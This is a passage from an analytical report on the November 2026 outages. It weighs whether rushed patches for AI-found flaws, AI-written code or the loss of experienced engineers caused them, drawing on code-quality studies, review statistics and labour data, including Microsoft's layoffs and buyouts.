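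Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters in Manila that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works". He was speaking about patching in general, and his department runs none of the systems that failed. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote on X that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches", but did not say which ones.

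Arora's and Itzchakov's companies sell security products, as does Sophos, whose chief executive, Joe Levy, told Lee that the disruptions reflected an industry hurrying to patch. Levy compared suddenly fixing a very old system to lifting the heaviest weights after six months away from the gym. Prince Kohli, who warned Deutscher about companies deploying fixes without understanding their effects, runs a software testing business. All of them could gain customers from public alarm about AI-found flaws. But security companies also have a reason not to blame patches, because they usually want customers to patch quickly, and admitting that patches break things might discourage some of them.

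Nadella's interest is more obvious. Microsoft also sells security software, and it had just suffered the largest outage of the series. Instability caused by defending customers against hackers is less embarrassing than an ordinary engineering mistake. But Nadella apologised for the outages in the same remarks, and his comment about instability was about what faster patching will do in general.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, who does not run a company that sells a remedy, told Forlini that staff have so many updates to apply that they cannot always test each one fully. His account supports the general idea that hurried patches can cause outages, but like most of the experts who spoke to the press that week, he did not claim to have examined any of the failed systems.

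### Which outages have a known patch behind them

The patching explanation is right about an outage only if four things are true: a security patch triggered the outage, AI had found the flaw it fixed, the organisation shortened its usual checks because of the hurry, and those checks would probably have caught the problem. If the last two are false, the outage is a patching failure of a kind that happened long before AI.

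| Outage | Publicly reported link to a patch | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Patches for PHP | Clayton, on the record, and unnamed sources |
| JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo | Patches for AI-found flaws, none of them identified | Unnamed sources and a spokesperson for Warner's team |
| Microsoft | A network fix first deployed in the summer, purpose not stated | Microsoft |
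| Apple | An internal update, purpose not stated | Apple |
| FAA | None; a contractor had been installing a new router | FAA |
| United, Marriott | None | The companies reported only technical faults |

The NSA is the only organisation in the table whose outage a named official has tied to particular security patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* adds that multiple sources gave the same cause. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, so the first two conditions hold, but the other two are uncertain. The PHP alert came in October and the network failed on 17 November, at least 17 days later, during maintenance the agency called scheduled and routine. Seventeen days may be fast for a classified network, but nobody has said publicly what the NSA's normal schedule is or whether it skipped any tests. Clayton described systems that did not come back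 up, which would also fit a restart problem that testing the patch might have missed.

The evidence about the banks is weaker. An unnamed source at one major bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches, but Reuters did not name the bank or attribute its outage to a patch. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, called the JPMorgan outage an "isolated incident". His description counts somewhat against the idea that one flood of patches disrupted several banks, though he may only have meant that the trouble would not spread. Kitson (2026) reports in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* that the regulator still plans a thorough investigation, which could settle the matter if it publishes its findings.

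Microsoft traced part of the failure to a defect in its summer network fix, which may well have been a security patch. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported on 25 November that Microsoft had not specified what the fix was for and had no further information to share immediately. Even if the fix did close a flaw found by AI, there would still need to be evidence that Microsoft rushed it. The defect stayed hidden for more than three months, so several extra weeks of testing might not have caught it.

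An internal update at Apple could have been a security patch or a new feature. The FAA's router installation was a change to equipment, and IANS notes that neither the FAA's statement nor the NSA's establishes AI-driven security updates as a shared cause. A supporter of this explanation could argue that the FAA replaced equipment because old routers had flaws, but would need a record of the reason for the installation.

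The patching explanation has one good partial case and several possible ones. It has more direct evidence than the replacement explanation, since no named official has tied any of the outages to particular AI-written code or to a particular engineer's departure. But the difference is smaller than the headlines suggest, and it depends mostly on evidence from the NSA.

### How both explanations could be true

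John Cosgrove, head of the security advisory firm Walden Advisory, combined the two explanations when he spoke to Reuters about the banks. He said the banks had used AI to cut costs in the short term and built up a "technical deficit". In his view, that might not have been a problem on its own, but AI now brings changes at a speed and scale that nobody can keep up with.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose three engineers at a bank each have six hours a day for reviewing patches, and a careful review takes two hours. Together they can review nine patches a day, and four usually arrive. Then:

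- AI-found flaws raise the number of patches to eight. Three engineers can still review them all.
- The bank instead lets one engineer go because it expects AI to make up the difference. The remaining two can review six patches, which is enough for the usual four.
- Both things happen. Eight patches arrive and the team can review only six properly, so it approves two after a glance.

If one of those two patches takes the bank offline, both explanations are correct, because either keeping the third engineer or having fewer patches would have left time for a proper review. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of the outage each cause produced. If a language model wrote the patch and careful reading would have revealed the mistake, the unread-code version of the replacement explanation also applies.

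Different numbers would favour one explanation over the other. With twelve patches a day, even the full team would fall behind, so the departure would not be needed to explain the mistake. With only one engineer left, the team could not review even the usual four patches, so the bank would fall behind without any rise in flaws found by AI. An investigator would therefore need to know how many patches arrived each day and how many engineers reviewed them, both before and after any staff cuts.

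Bank of America's use of contractors doesn't clearly support either explanation. The bank was adding people to its patching work, the opposite of what we would expect if it had simply replaced engineers with AI. But a thousand newcomers would not have known the bank's systems as well as people who had worked on them for years, so the hiring could have added workers without restoring any tacit knowledge the bank had lost. Judging this would require knowing what the contractors did and whether the bank had earlier let go of people who could have done it better.

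Both explanations can also apply to the same outage, if a hurried patch starts it and a lack of experienced engineers makes it last longer. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that disruption at the NSA lasted three days. A hurried patch does not by itself explain why the repair took that long. The length does not establish that the agency lacked experienced staff either, because restarting many classified systems safely may take days.

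The history of the change would help separate the causes, especially the time between the report of the flaw and the release of the fix. A patch released on the normal schedule would count against the hurried-patch explanation, even if AI had found the flaw. If a person wrote the patch and an experienced, fully staffed team approved it in a rush, that would count against the replacement explanation.

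PHP also allows a comparison between organisations, because a great many had to install similar patches in the same few weeks. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the work led to some limited outages and delays. Researchers could check whether those failures were more common at organisations that had recently cut engineers. If they were equally common elsewhere, after allowing for the age and size of the systems, the patches would look like the main cause. If they were concentrated among organisations that had made cuts, staffing would matter too.

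The next year or two may provide another test. Steinhauer expects the discovery of flaws to peak and then slow as companies repair the underlying problems. After that peak, outages caused by hurried patches should become less common, while those caused by AI-written code or missing engineers should continue, including after changes unrelated to security.

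## Does AI-written code fail more often?

The faulty-code version of the replacement explanation depends partly on whether AI-written changes fail more often than human-written ones. The best evidence comes from two companies. Neither had to undo AI-written changes unusually often, although at Google such changes failed more often before release. None of the studies counted outages like November's.

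Most of these studies count pull requests. A pull request is a change that a programmer submits for review and merges into the shared code after approval. It contains one or more commits, which are the smaller steps the programmer saved. Reverting a change means undoing it with another change, which is a common way to carry out a rollback.

### Three ways AI could cause more failures

AI-written changes may fail more often than human-written ones. A company that uses AI may also make more changes, and so have more failures even if the failure rate stays the same. Its changes may also be larger, which creates more places for errors and gives reviewers more to read.

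Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 100 fails, which gives ten failures. It would have 20 if the failure rate doubled, but also if it made 2,000 changes at the old rate, so the number of failures alone isn't enough to tell which happened. The size of each change also affects the failure rate. If every line is equally likely to contain an error, a 90-line change is about three times as likely to fail as a 30-line one, even if its author is just as careful.

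The remedies differ too. Better models or more careful programmers would lower the error rate. A company that makes too many changes may instead need more reviewers or fewer releases, and one whose changes are too large could split them up.

### How much code AI writes

At Google, AI's share of newly submitted code rose from 29 per cent in April 2025 to 69 per cent in March 2026, according to *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Google, where editing tools record which characters came from a model, so they did not have to guess which code AI had written.

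Figures for the wider industry are rougher. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in Python, a programming language, and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI-authored code made up more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026. DX sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and its customers may use AI more than other companies do.

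*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a much lower number for public code from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. Only 17 per cent of their pull requests showed traceable use of AI by mid-2026. Many programmers use AI without leaving a trace, so this is best read as a minimum.

The best-known figure for Microsoft dates from April 2025, when Satya Nadella said that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the code in the company's repositories. The share of new code written this way is probably much higher now if Microsoft has followed Google's path. But a company-wide average is a poor guide to any one component, and much of the software that large organisations run is older than AI coding tools.

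### What happened to the changes

Tran and colleagues tracked 3.52 million changes at Google over a year and looked more closely at those in C++, a language common in systems that must run fast. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. A build failure happens before release, when the company's automatic systems cannot turn the code into a working program. Engineers reverted AI-written changes only about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones.

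Reviewers worked harder to get that result, opening 1.92 times as many threads that had to be resolved before an AI-written change could go in. The changes also took 19 per cent longer to merge. Tran and colleagues conclude that Google's automatic checks and reviewers catch the worst errors. If so, a company with weaker checks might release some of the faults that Google stops, and its reverts could follow the pattern of Google's build failures more closely.

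The AI-written and human-written changes weren't fully comparable. The typical AI-written change had 89 lines, against 33 for a human-written one, and larger changes would normally fail more often. But a larger share of each AI-written change was new code, and adding code is often safer than altering code that other programs already depend on. This may partly explain the low revert rate. Google sells AI coding tools, so it benefits from a reassuring result, though Tran and colleagues published unflattering results as well.

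One of these, memory use, could matter in an outage. It grew by about 36 per cent over the year in the parts of programs that AI had mostly written, and by 25 per cent in those that people had mostly written. This can happen without any single change looking faulty. As a service's memory use grows, it has less memory to spare when some of its servers go down, so inefficient code could contribute to a failure that started elsewhere.

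*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company had labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

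Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as AI wrote more of the code. If AI-written changes had failed much more often, that share should have grown. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-authored work soon after merging it. In the following 7 or 14 days, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

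The company did not assign AI to changes at random, and employees may have chosen safer tasks for it. Reviewers had also become more lenient, and the company was making more changes of every kind, which can make the revert share look small. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out slower damage. That reading is fair, because their data would probably have shown a tripling of the failure rate but might not have shown a modest rise.

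Studies of public projects are less precise because outsiders can't always tell whether a person or an AI wrote the code. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compares open-source projects before and after they took up AI. Commits that fixed bugs rose by 13.3 per cent at first and then declined, but neither change was statistically significant, and the failure rate of automatic checks didn't clearly change. Activity in these projects fell from an average of 19.2 commits a month to 7.7. A less active project may leave more bugs unfound, so these results are weaker evidence of good quality than they first appear.

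There is evidence that AI leaves errors behind. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 AI-authored commits in 6,299 public projects and tracked the problems they introduced. About 22.7 per cent of them were still in the latest version of the code. Some could be latent defects, but many problems of this kind never do any harm. People leave errors behind too, as the decade-old flaws in PHP showed, so we would need a comparable figure for human-written code to tell whether AI does worse.

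CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists the report among its sources. CodeRabbit's business depends on customers believing that AI-written code needs checking. If the company counted issues per change, some of the difference could also come from AI-written changes being larger.

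All of these studies begin once a programmer has saved a change. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines the stage before that, in a project where an AI model wrote all the code. In 15 of 105 episodes of writing (14 per cent), the model made a mistake that it corrected before saving. Eight of the mistakes were in the tests, four were in the program itself (about 4 per cent of episodes), and three were failures to update a test. Nobody has a comparable figure for people, whose early mistakes also usually disappear before anyone records them. Errors that survive matter more for outages than those the model corrects before saving.

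### Why a revert is a poor stand-in for an outage

At the invented library, the staff ended the outage by removing the security patch. A researcher who counted reverts would have recorded the patch as a failure and the old logging program as sound, although the defect was in the logging program. If a person had written the patch and an AI model had written the logging program, the researcher would have attributed the failure to the person.

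Timing is a problem too. A study that followed each change for 14 days would have counted Microsoft's summer network fix as a success, because its bug did no harm for months. Each of the common measures has some such gap:

| Measure | When it registers trouble | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Build failure | Before release | Faults that appear only under real traffic |
| Revert | When engineers undo a change, usually soon after release | Faults they repair with a new change, and latent defects |
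| Later bug fix | When someone notices an error and repairs it | Whether the error came from the recent change or an older one |
| Problem found by scanning the code | Whenever someone runs the scan | Whether the problem would ever do harm |
| Incident | When a service suffers | Which change caused it, if any did |

A revert can also be a good sign. A team that undoes a doubtful change within minutes will have more reverts than one that leaves it running, and may have fewer outages. Most reverts deal with problems the public never notices.

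Large outages are also too rare for most studies to compare. Suppose human-written changes cause one large outage per 100,000 changes and AI-written changes cause two. In a study with 100,000 changes of each kind, about the size of He and colleagues', we would expect only three outages in total, so chance could easily produce or hide the difference. Google's 3.52 million changes might be enough to detect it, but Tran and colleagues did not report outages.

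### Surveys and vendors' figures

The evidence least favourable to AI comes from surveys and from companies that sell engineering tools. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys technology workers about how they build and release software. According to the software vendor Encore (2026), DORA found in 2024 that each 25 per cent rise in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2 per cent fall in delivery stability, which is how reliably new releases work without needing repair.

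In DORA's next annual survey, of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was now associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Harvey and DeBellis think that a higher volume of changes leads to instability where teams lack good automated tests and other controls.

In a passage quoted by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, DORA estimates that if two people work in the same circumstances, the one who uses more AI will report higher code quality but less stable delivery. Both could be true if the code is fine but there is more of it than the release process can handle. Respondents may also overrate code they produced with AI and report more accurately on releases that went wrong. A survey can't establish which explanation is right. DORA measured these effects in standard deviations, Nathen Harvey told TechTarget, so they do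 not translate directly into a number of failed releases.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating costs and contains no new survey. It warns companies to expect a period of instability when they adopt AI. According to Kodus' *DORA 2026*, a vendor's summary, the guide's sample calculation has releases rising from 50 to 56 a year and the share that fail rising from 5 to 6 per cent, which increases expected failures from 2.5 to about 3.4 a year. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, though people could easily mistake them for findings.

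The most alarming figure is a 242.7 per cent rise in incidents per pull request, from *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* by Faros, which sells a platform for tracking engineering work. Its data cover 22,000 developers and also show a 54 per cent rise in bugs per developer and a 51.3 per cent rise in the size of pull requests. Unlike DORA's, these figures come from customers' records and include problems in live systems, which are closer to outages than reverts are.

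The incident figure is hard to believe as a measure of AI's errors, however. It means that incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their earlier level. For AI's errors alone to explain that rise, AI-written changes would have to cause incidents 3.4 times as often as human-written ones, even if AI had written none of the changes before and all of them afterwards. If AI wrote only 60 per cent of the later changes, they would have to do so about five times as often. Nothing in the Google study or in He and colleagues' study comes close to that. Customers may have started to record more incidents, or more of the incidents may have had causes other than new code. Heavier workloads could also have made human-written changes fail more often, which would be a harm caused by AI but not by errors in its code.

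Other vendors report less dramatic results. DX reports that the share of changes that fail has become more volatile, with many organisations now seeing swings of about 3 percentage points against an industry benchmark of 4 per cent. A company could therefore go from 4 per cent to 7, or to 1, so more volatility does not necessarily mean a higher average. DX thinks AI amplified this volatility but did not create it.

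CircleCI sells software that tests code changes automatically. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), described AI-generated code as overwhelming delivery systems at the start of the year. By August, data from more than 22 million automated runs showed that success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low. A general collapse in the quality of AI-written code is therefore unlikely to have caused the November outages, although code from the months with low success rates could still contain hidden defects.

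### More changes, and less time to read them

The evidence that AI increases the number of code changes is much stronger than the evidence that it makes each change worse. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Some of that growth must come from programmers who would have written the code anyway, and from tools that now label their commits.

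In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) dealt with this by matching each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Three generations of tools, from simple autocompletion to agents that work alone, together raised commits by 180 per cent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by 30 per cent. Total use of new apps did not grow in any of the four app marketplaces studied.

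Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, since people still have to review code and prepare releases. Fewer releases mean fewer opportunities for software to fail, but each release may be riskier. If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to only 1.3 times, the average release contains more than twice as many commits. It is uncertain whether that happens at a bank or an airline, because the study does not cover most software that companies write for their own use. The study also did not count failures.

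Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers and found that they produced about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Engineers may use AI most in weeks when they have more to do, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before the change, roughly 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were 310, and about 99 had none, a ninefold rise. Automatic AI reviews covered 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, so most of those that no human reviewed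 probably got some check.

This supports one part of the unread-code version of the replacement explanation, that people stop reading the code. It does not show that their reading would have prevented failures, because the share of changes that were reverted stayed low while human review declined.

Human-written changes seem to receive less attention too. In the public projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 per cent for the others. Some of those others must contain AI-written code that left no trace, and reviewers may comment less because an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points. Still, the drop fits the indirect form of the unread-code version, and a comparison between AI-written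 and human-written changes would miss any failures caused that way.

Companies can adapt to the larger number of code changes that come with AI. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. If such measures halve the share of changes that fail, a company can make twice as many changes without more failures.

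The number of code changes may also grow least in old systems. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and that smaller rise could have been due to chance. Banks and government agencies depend on a lot of old software, so they may have seen less of this growth than a young software company.

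### How to divide the blame

Suppose AI writes 600 of a company's 1,000 changes and people write the other 400. If 1 per cent of the human-written changes fail, and AI-written changes fail 1.5 times as often, then four human-written changes and nine AI-written ones fail. AI-written code is involved in 9 of the 13 failures, or 69 per cent.

But if people had written those 600 changes, six would still have failed. Only three failures, or 23 per cent of the total, are due to AI's higher failure rate. Blaming AI for every failure in AI-written code would overstate the effect of that higher rate threefold.

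In general, let *p* be the share of changes that AI writes and *r* their failure rate relative to human-written changes. If we count the failures that an all-human team would have had as 1, the company has 1 + *p*(*r* − 1). The part due to the higher rate is *p*(*r* − 1), so its share of all failures is:

*p*(*r* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

The share that merely involves AI-written code is *pr* / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)). The two shares are far apart for any plausible values:

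| Share of changes AI writes (*p*) | Relative failure rate (*r*) | Failures involving AI-written code | Failures due to its higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 39% | 13% |
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 69% | 23% |
| 60% | 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 93% | 31% |

If AI writes 60 per cent of a company's changes and they are as reliable as human-written ones, 60 per cent of the failures in new changes should involve AI-written code. Investigators who find AI-written code behind most failures at such a company would therefore learn almost nothing about whether AI was worse than its engineers.

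The share of 60 per cent is realistic, because AI had written most of the code in about 60 per cent of Google's C++ changes in the last month of Tran and colleagues' study. At the study's revert ratio of 0.9, Google would have about 6 per cent fewer reverts than if people had written all the code. At the study's build-failure ratio of 1.3, AI's higher failure rate would cause about 15 per cent of build failures.

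The formula leaves out the number of changes. Suppose the company uses AI to make 2,000 changes instead of 1,000, and AI-written changes are as reliable as human-written ones. Failures double from 10 to 20. If AI-written changes instead fail 1.5 times as often, there are 26 failures. Of the 16 extra failures, 10 come from making more changes, 3 from the higher failure rate on the original number of changes, and 3 from the higher rate on the additional changes.

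If people's failure rate stayed the same, AI-written changes would have to fail one-sixth as often as human-written ones for the company to make 2,000 changes with only ten failures. No study has found anything like that. But the extra changes may be safer than the old ones, and some repair defects. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while new features rose to 2.1 times. If those fixes mostly removed older errors, the extra changes could prevent some failures as well as cause others.

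Public counts of outages give mixed support to the idea that more changes lead to more outages. Woodruff's tracker shows a rise, while Ookla's figures show a decline. If Ookla is right and the number of changes has at least doubled across the industry, either each change has become much less likely to cause a large outage or most large outages never depended on the number of changes.

If a failure happened because AI helped a company release more changes, it supports a weaker claim than the one in Technical.ly's description of Allen's post. AI would have contributed, but the failure could have happened even if the AI-written code was good and no experienced engineers had left. A company could have had the same failure by hiring twice as many good engineers and releasing twice as many changes.

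For a single outage, it is useful to estimate the chance that the failure would not have happened if a person had written the change. When investigators know only that AI wrote it, a reasonable estimate is (*r* − 1) / *r*, where *r* is how many times as often AI-written changes fail as human-written ones. This is one in three when *r* is 1.5, and more than one in two only when *r* is above 2. The estimate would be higher if the error is typical of language models, and lower if experienced engineers often make it too.

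## Were experienced engineers replaced, and does losing them matter?

AI could have contributed to an outage without writing any of the code that failed, if a company let experienced engineers go because of AI and then needed them during the outage. This explanation is right only if experienced engineers left because of AI and their absence made outages more likely or longer.

Across the US economy, there is little sign that AI has pushed out experienced workers. People looking for their first job have struggled most. Microsoft did lose thousands of long-serving staff in the months before its outage, though apparently because it was cutting costs. Research on software teams suggests that losing experienced people makes software worse, but the research measured defects, not outages.

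### Job cuts that employers blamed on AI

US employers cited AI as a reason for 121,401 announced job cuts from January to October 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The count for all of 2025 was 54,836.

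Most of the 2026 job cuts that employers blamed on AI came well before the outages. Employers had blamed AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which leaves fewer than 9,000 for August through October. This timing doesn't rule out harm in November, since an engineer who left in June would still have been missing.

AI job cuts jumped again in November, to 20,992. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) attributes the jump to insurers and makers of consumer products, such as Procter & Gamble, which plans to shrink its supply workforce through 2030. Those cuts came too late to explain the outages, and most were in the wrong industries.

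Blumenfeld (2026) wrote in *Challenger Report* that technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts between January and November, 16 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, while cuts across all industries fell by 41 per cent. But the technology cuts may include salespeople and recruiters as well as engineers, and no government agency counts the programmers who have lost jobs to AI.

By contrast, announced government job cuts fell by 92 per cent to 23,794. That implies roughly 300,000 in the same months of 2025, when the federal government set out to shrink its workforce. If the FAA or the NSA lost many experienced people, that more likely happened in 2025 than in 2026.

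All these figures record what employers announced and the reasons they gave. Some announced cuts never happen, and nobody checks the reasons. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that talk of AI replacing large numbers of workers does not match the labour data.

An employer might name AI in any of these situations:

- A model now writes the tests that an engineer used to write, so the company lets the engineer go.
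- The company still needs the engineer's work but would rather spend the salary on data centres.
- Sales are weak and the company would have cut the job anyway, but AI sounds better to investors.

The company loses the engineer's knowledge whatever the reason for the cut. But if it would have cut the job anyway, AI did not cause the loss, even if the press release said it did. If the company cut the job to spend the salary on data centres, AI did contribute, even if no model could do any part of the engineer's work. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that AI was replacing the money for those roles whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. If the company soon advertises the same job again, which outsiders can check, AI probably wasn't doing the work.

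### Younger and older workers

The best evidence on who has lost out comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared the top two-fifths with the rest.

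Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 11 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in other occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers had no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. The pattern looks similar for software developers alone. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms had grown by 6 to 12 per cent.

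Headcounts by age can't show whether the same people stayed. Suppose a bank loses a 50-year-old engineer who has looked after its payment system for two decades and hires a 50-year-old engineer from an airline. The count stays the same, but the bank has lost the first engineer's unwritten knowledge of the system.

The payroll records also show that since 2022 the share of workers leaving their employers has fallen in every age group, in both exposed and less exposed jobs. The gap for young workers came from companies hiring fewer of them. On average, then, companies should have been losing this kind of knowledge more slowly than before.

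A disastrous cut in one team might not show up in an average over millions of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention tentative evidence from California that layoffs have been more common among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

Other research mostly agrees about young workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a British study with a similar result, and Danish and American studies that found no clear effect on overall employment.

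Whether AI caused the slump in junior hiring is less certain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the researchers do not present their figures as estimates of AI's effect. The OECD thinks language models have played only a limited part in young people's difficulties, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

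None of this supports the claim that experienced engineers were replaced, because the dispute is over why young people are doing badly in the job market. The OECD also reported that people aged 55 to 64 accounted for two-thirds of employment growth between 2024 and 2026.

Demand for software workers is recovering too, and International Business Times reports that the recovery favours experienced developers. An index of US software job advertisements on Indeed was 78.1 in October 2026, up 28 per cent from its low in May 2025. It was still a third of its 2022 peak, so an engineer who lost a job this year faced a much harder market than one who lost a job four years ago.

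One possible reason for the age gap is that language models are good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and poor at tacit knowledge. In the payroll data, employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. The measure of tacit knowledge is rough, since it is based largely on how much experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires. But the pattern suggests that employers in general have valued experience more since they adopted AI.

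The fall in junior hiring could cause a shortage of experienced engineers later. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), based on interviews with eight junior and six senior software engineers in South Korea, found that seniors now use AI to do much of the work juniors used to learn from. But this effect is too slow to explain the November 2026 outages. Someone who couldn't get a job at 23 in 2023 would, if hired, have had only about three years' experience by then. The shortage of seniors would start to matter in the 2030s.

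### Who left Microsoft

Losing twenty key people could hurt a company, whatever the national averages are. Microsoft's departures are the best documented of any organisation in the November series.

| Period | Event | Number of people | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Layoffs | More than 6,000 | Of 1,985 in Washington state, 817 were software engineers |
| July 2025 | Layoffs | About 9,000 | No full breakdown by role or length of service |
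| April to June 2026 | Voluntary retirement | About 3,000 | Age and years of service added up to at least 70 |
| July 2026 | Layoffs | About 4,800 | Mostly in sales to businesses and the Xbox games division |
| October 2026 | Exit offer | About 60,000 eligible | Nobody leaves under it until 31 December |

Microsoft's May 2025 layoffs hit engineers harder than its stated plans implied. The company had talked of removing layers of management, but Halverson reported in *Hit hardest in Microsoft layoffs?* that fewer than 17 per cent of the people it laid off in Washington state were managers, while 41 per cent were software engineers.

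Microsoft did not publish how long they had worked there. One engineer who spoke to Halverson had been there for a year and a half. Others affected by the 2025 cuts had been there for more than 20 years, and the cuts reached staff working on Windows and the Azure cloud service, according to CRN's *Microsoft Confirms Plan To Cut Thousands of Employees This Summer*.

The retirement scheme is the strongest evidence for the lost-staff explanation, because it selected people for their age and experience. A 50-year-old with 20 years at the company would have qualified. About 8,750 people in the United States were eligible, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), and Microsoft had never offered buyouts on that scale. Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, wrote in a memo that some of those eligible had spent decades "shaping Microsoft into what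 it is today", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI*.

Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* that more than 30 per cent, or around 3,000 people, accepted the offer. They were little more than 1 per cent of Microsoft's staff, but a much larger share of the people who remember how its older systems came about. There is no public information on how many were engineers or whether any had worked on the email service.

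The October exit offer received more attention after the outage, but it cannot have removed anyone from the repair on 12 November because participants leave on the last day of the year. Some engineering groups are not taking part, and the number who leave may be far below 60,000. *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson pointed to similar schemes at other companies, where 3 to 5 per cent accepted. At that rate, 1,800 to 3,000 of the 60,000 would leave. Millward's estimate of 18,000 assumes that people accept as readily as those near retirement did, which seems unlikely.

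Coleman said in July that the 4,800 eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI", but acknowledged that AI was changing how people worked. The announcement, *The latest in our company transformation*, also said the company was focusing its people and investments on its priorities. Microsoft has an interest in playing down replacement, because it sells AI to customers whose own staff may fear it, but its account fits with what outsiders thought.

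Herrera wrote that the company was cutting costs while it spent billions on data centres. One commentator on the spring buyouts told Fortune (2026) that Microsoft's people were doing jobs it needed, "maybe at prices that are too high". If so, Microsoft let veterans go because they were expensive, while AI spending was using up its money. That supports Betteridge's account of the outage better than Technical.ly's description of code replacing developers.

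Microsoft also kept hiring. It had 223,000 employees at the end of June 2026, only 5,000 fewer than a year before, even though it had announced 9,000 cuts in July 2025. So it must have hired at least 4,000 people over the year, besides replacing everyone who resigned or retired. Any shortage was therefore of long-serving employees rather than of staff in general.

### How lost experience could cause or prolong an outage

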